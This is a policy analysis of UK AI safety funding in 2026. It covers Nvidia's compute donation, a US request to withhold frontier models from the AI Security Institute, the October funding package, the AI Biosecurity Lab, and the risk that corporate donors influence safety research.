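凤凰网 reported that by April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that its findings had led to changes before release. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, said in October that the institute was well equipped to lead on global regulation.

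In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister argued that no country can deal with AI alone, partly because developers now release increasingly capable models openly. Narayan wants AISI to help shape international technical standards, and promised a first list of areas for progress on the day of the speech.

Nvidia's donation provides compute, one of the things that testing requires. It does not provide access to closed models, and that access had become uncertain in the weeks before the pledge.

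### The American request to withhold models

AISI has no legal right to test a company's model before release. Leading developers have voluntarily allowed this since the government set AISI up in 2023. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

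*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

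Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It offered the model only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

Some reporters called the request a ban. Butcher (2026) used "ban" in the headline *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, and Meese wrote that President Trump had forbidden American companies to test their models at AISI. Reuters used the more accurate word, "requested", in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The difference matters legally but may have mattered little in practice. As Stan noted, the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had good reason to take a request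 seriously.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them to comment. The next day, the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

AISI's later publications are stronger evidence that the restriction eased. Its October study of supply-chain attacks included 300 runs of Mythos 5.1, and in December AISI reported results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Nvidia announced its donation in the same week as the reversal, but nothing in the reports connects the two.

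Even a short delay harms AISI's work, because a test before release can lead the developer to fix a fault before the public is exposed to it. AISI could not run Mythos 5.1 without Anthropic's cooperation, so more compute would not have solved the problem. Donated GPUs would have let British researchers continue working on open-weight models they had already downloaded, which no government can easily recall.

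### The October funding package

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the government announced a package of more than £600 million for AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these items among others:

| Item | Public money |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million, including £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab |
| AI Security Institute | An additional £120 million |
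| Centre to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | An additional £60 million |
| Study of how AI will change jobs and industry | £10 million a year |

HM Treasury placed the first four items in the table, which total £415 million, under AI security. Much of the rest of the package is industrial policy, such as investment in companies and chip design, so Stan's description of the whole package as money for AI security in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) is too broad.

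AISI's £120 million is about a fifth of the package. It adds to the institute's existing budget, but HM Treasury did not say how large that budget is or how many years the new money has to cover, so the announcement does not show how fast AISI can grow. For comparison, the government gave AISI's forerunner, a taskforce set up in 2023, an initial £100 million. Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

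Nvidia's donation, worth about £189 million, is larger than AISI's increase, but AISI can spend its money on whatever it needs most. At £120,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, £120 million would pay 200 researchers for five years. Narayan put AISI's present technical staff at over a hundred. Nvidia's compute would not cover any of their salaries, but it would let researchers elsewhere run experiments that AISI's new money was not meant to fund.

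### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The government is contributing £100 million to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are donating up to £200 million between them. The lab's first tasks will be to detect new biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

Like Nvidia's donation, the companies' share is in kind rather than in cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in compute and credits for its models, as well as access through its biodefence programme. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may offer access to its models, while the British company Basecamp Research will share AI models of biology.

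A model credit is a prepaid right to use a company's model. At $24 for a long agent run with Mythos 5.2, a credit of £100 million ($132 million) would pay for about 5.5 million runs. That value is what a customer would pay. The cost to Anthropic could be much lower, because the price of a token has to cover more than the electricity and chip time needed to produce it. The stated value of Nvidia's donation is also based on what a customer would pay rather than on the company's own cost.

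| | Nvidia's pledge | AI Biosecurity Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | None announced | £100 million |
| Company contribution | Compute valued at about £189 million over five years | Up to £200 million in compute, credits, access and support |
| Who will run it | Not announced | An independent non-profit organisation |
| What the donation can run | Any model whose weights researchers have | With credits, the donor's own models |
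| Still undisclosed in October | Host, commercial terms and selection process | Director, site, start date and period of the public funding |

The laboratory's design has advantages over Nvidia's scheme. Its public money can pay staff even if a company withdraws, and with two large donors it depends less on either one. An independent organisation can also set its own research plan, though Stan reported only that the laboratory would follow AISI's model, which leaves unclear how much say the companies will have.

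Nvidia's compute also gives researchers more freedom to choose their models. With GPUs, a group can switch whenever a better open-weight model appears, and it can keep an old version to repeat an experiment. Credits limit a group to the versions that the donor still offers. The laboratory may accept that limit because OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are closed, so GPUs would not give it access to them.

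### Why researchers accept company compute

Companies have most of the resources for large AI experiments. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Academics who refuse help from industry can still do good work on small models, but some faults appear only in large ones.

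Replacing Nvidia's $50 million a year would cost the government about £38 million. It could afford that, but the spending would compete with hospitals, schools and other science for funding. Ministers would find it hard to justify refusing a donation and then paying for the same chips, especially if Nvidia attached few conditions.

Supporters also argue that companies can act faster than governments, but Nvidia's pledge is not yet evidence of this. No award of compute was public by early December, more than seven weeks after the announcement. In the summer's AI Open Access round, UKRI let the first projects start just over five weeks after applications closed. The comparison is not exact, because planning that round took additional time, but UKRI already has an allocation process and Nvidia has yet to describe one.

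It also seems fair for Nvidia to help pay for research on what AI agents might do, since it earns a great deal from selling the chips that developers use to build them. A tax would be more dependable than donations, because a company decides how much to donate, but Britain has no such tax on AI chips.

### How a donor can influence research

Financial links between technology companies and academics are common. In a 2021 paper, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could determine had received support from large technology companies. This does not show that the funding changed anyone's findings.

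Medicine has better evidence on that question. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and medical-device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Differences in standard measures of research quality did not explain the gap.

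The comparison with Nvidia is imperfect because a drug company usually sponsors trials of its own product, whereas most British researchers would use the donated GPUs to study agents that other companies built. The medical evidence is most relevant to research on OpenShell and Sentry, where a favourable result would help Nvidia directly.

For other research, Nvidia is more likely to influence which questions people ask. It benefits when organisations use more AI agents, and safeguards make customers more willing to use them. It would benefit much less from research concluding that some agents are too dangerous to deploy, or that developers should train large models more slowly. Nvidia could discourage such work without suppressing it by defining the programme as engineering, because researchers would write applications to match.

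Nvidia's three research subjects already lean that way. They are worthwhile, and no donor has to support every kind of safety research. But it would be a problem if Nvidia's compute became such a large share of the field's resources that researchers stopped pursuing questions outside those subjects. Public funding for those other questions would be the best protection, and the £120 million for AISI could help provide it.

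### Withdrawal and political favour

A donor can also stop giving. If BOLD planned a five-year project around donated chips and lost them after two years, its students and fellows would be unable to finish their experiments. A change in American policy could cause the same loss. Nvidia is an American company too, and the September request shows that the US government can disrupt British safety research without passing a law. That request concerned models. Chips already installed in a British data centre would be harder to withhold, but Nvidia would have to replace them during the five years for the research to keep up.

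In the announcement of the October package, ten days after Huang presented the pledge, Narayan warned that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The minister can welcome Nvidia's chips without contradicting that warning as long as Britain has alternatives. The two would be harder to reconcile if the donation led the government to spend less on public computers or made British researchers reluctant to try British chips. The government has announced more money for AI since the pledge, which is some evidence against the first concern.

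This tension predates the donation. In uktech.news (2025), Mark Boost, chief executive of the cloud company Civo, welcomed an earlier Nvidia deal with the UK as "a real step forward" for skills, but also discussed the country's long-term resilience. Civo has a commercial interest in the subject, but an organisation can benefit from a supplier and still depend on it too much.

Donations may also win favour with government. Nvidia has an interest in how ministers treat data centres, electricity supply and AI regulation, and its donation supports the G20 presidency. There is no public evidence that Nvidia asked for anything in return or that ministers offered it. But officials may hesitate to criticise a company whose help they have praised, and this would be hard to detect from outside.

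Narayan's speech contains a good argument for keeping public expertise strong. Narayan said that Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government created an inspectorate, with four inspectors at first for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws. An inspectorate that relied on mill owners for equipment would have had a reason to go easy on them. AISI is in a stronger position because the government funds it, although it still relies on companies for access to their models.

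### Independent allocation and published terms

The most important safeguard still undecided is who allocates Nvidia's compute. Nvidia could do it fastest because it would not have to appoint anyone, but it would then choose who gets to examine its own products. The three named recipients have the expertise, but they should not judge applications from groups that might compete with them for compute time.

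AISI has distributed a company's money before, when it awarded UCL a grant funded by OpenAI's Alignment Team for a project on emergent misalignment. The same arrangement could work for compute, with Nvidia paying and AISI selecting the projects. AISI knows the field well, but it may want some of the compute itself and would then need to stay out of decisions on its own applications.

UKRI would have less at stake. It already allocates time on the AI Research Resource, so it could add a round for safety research without a new process. However, it has limited knowledge of this small and fast-moving field. The best arrangement would probably be for UKRI to run the competition with technical advice from AISI and reviewers from overseas. That would also give the government the formal role it now lacks, though it would take some staff time.

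An independent panel can choose only among the projects that the contract allows. If the contract required every project to use OpenShell, the panel could not support a study of a rival tool. The government should therefore ask Nvidia to publish the conditions before applications open, with only genuine commercial secrets removed. Afterwards, the allocator should publish each award with its subject and GPU-hours, so that readers can see, for example, whether projects on Nvidia's own products took 10% of the compute or 60%.

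Publication would not stop Nvidia from ending the donation, so researchers also need notice and a reserve. A year's notice would let most groups finish their current experiments or find other compute. The government could set aside a public reserve equal to six months of the donation, about £19 million at Nvidia's valuation, or roughly 3% of the October package. If Nvidia kept its promise, UKRI could spend the reserve at the end of the five years on safety research outside Nvidia's programme.
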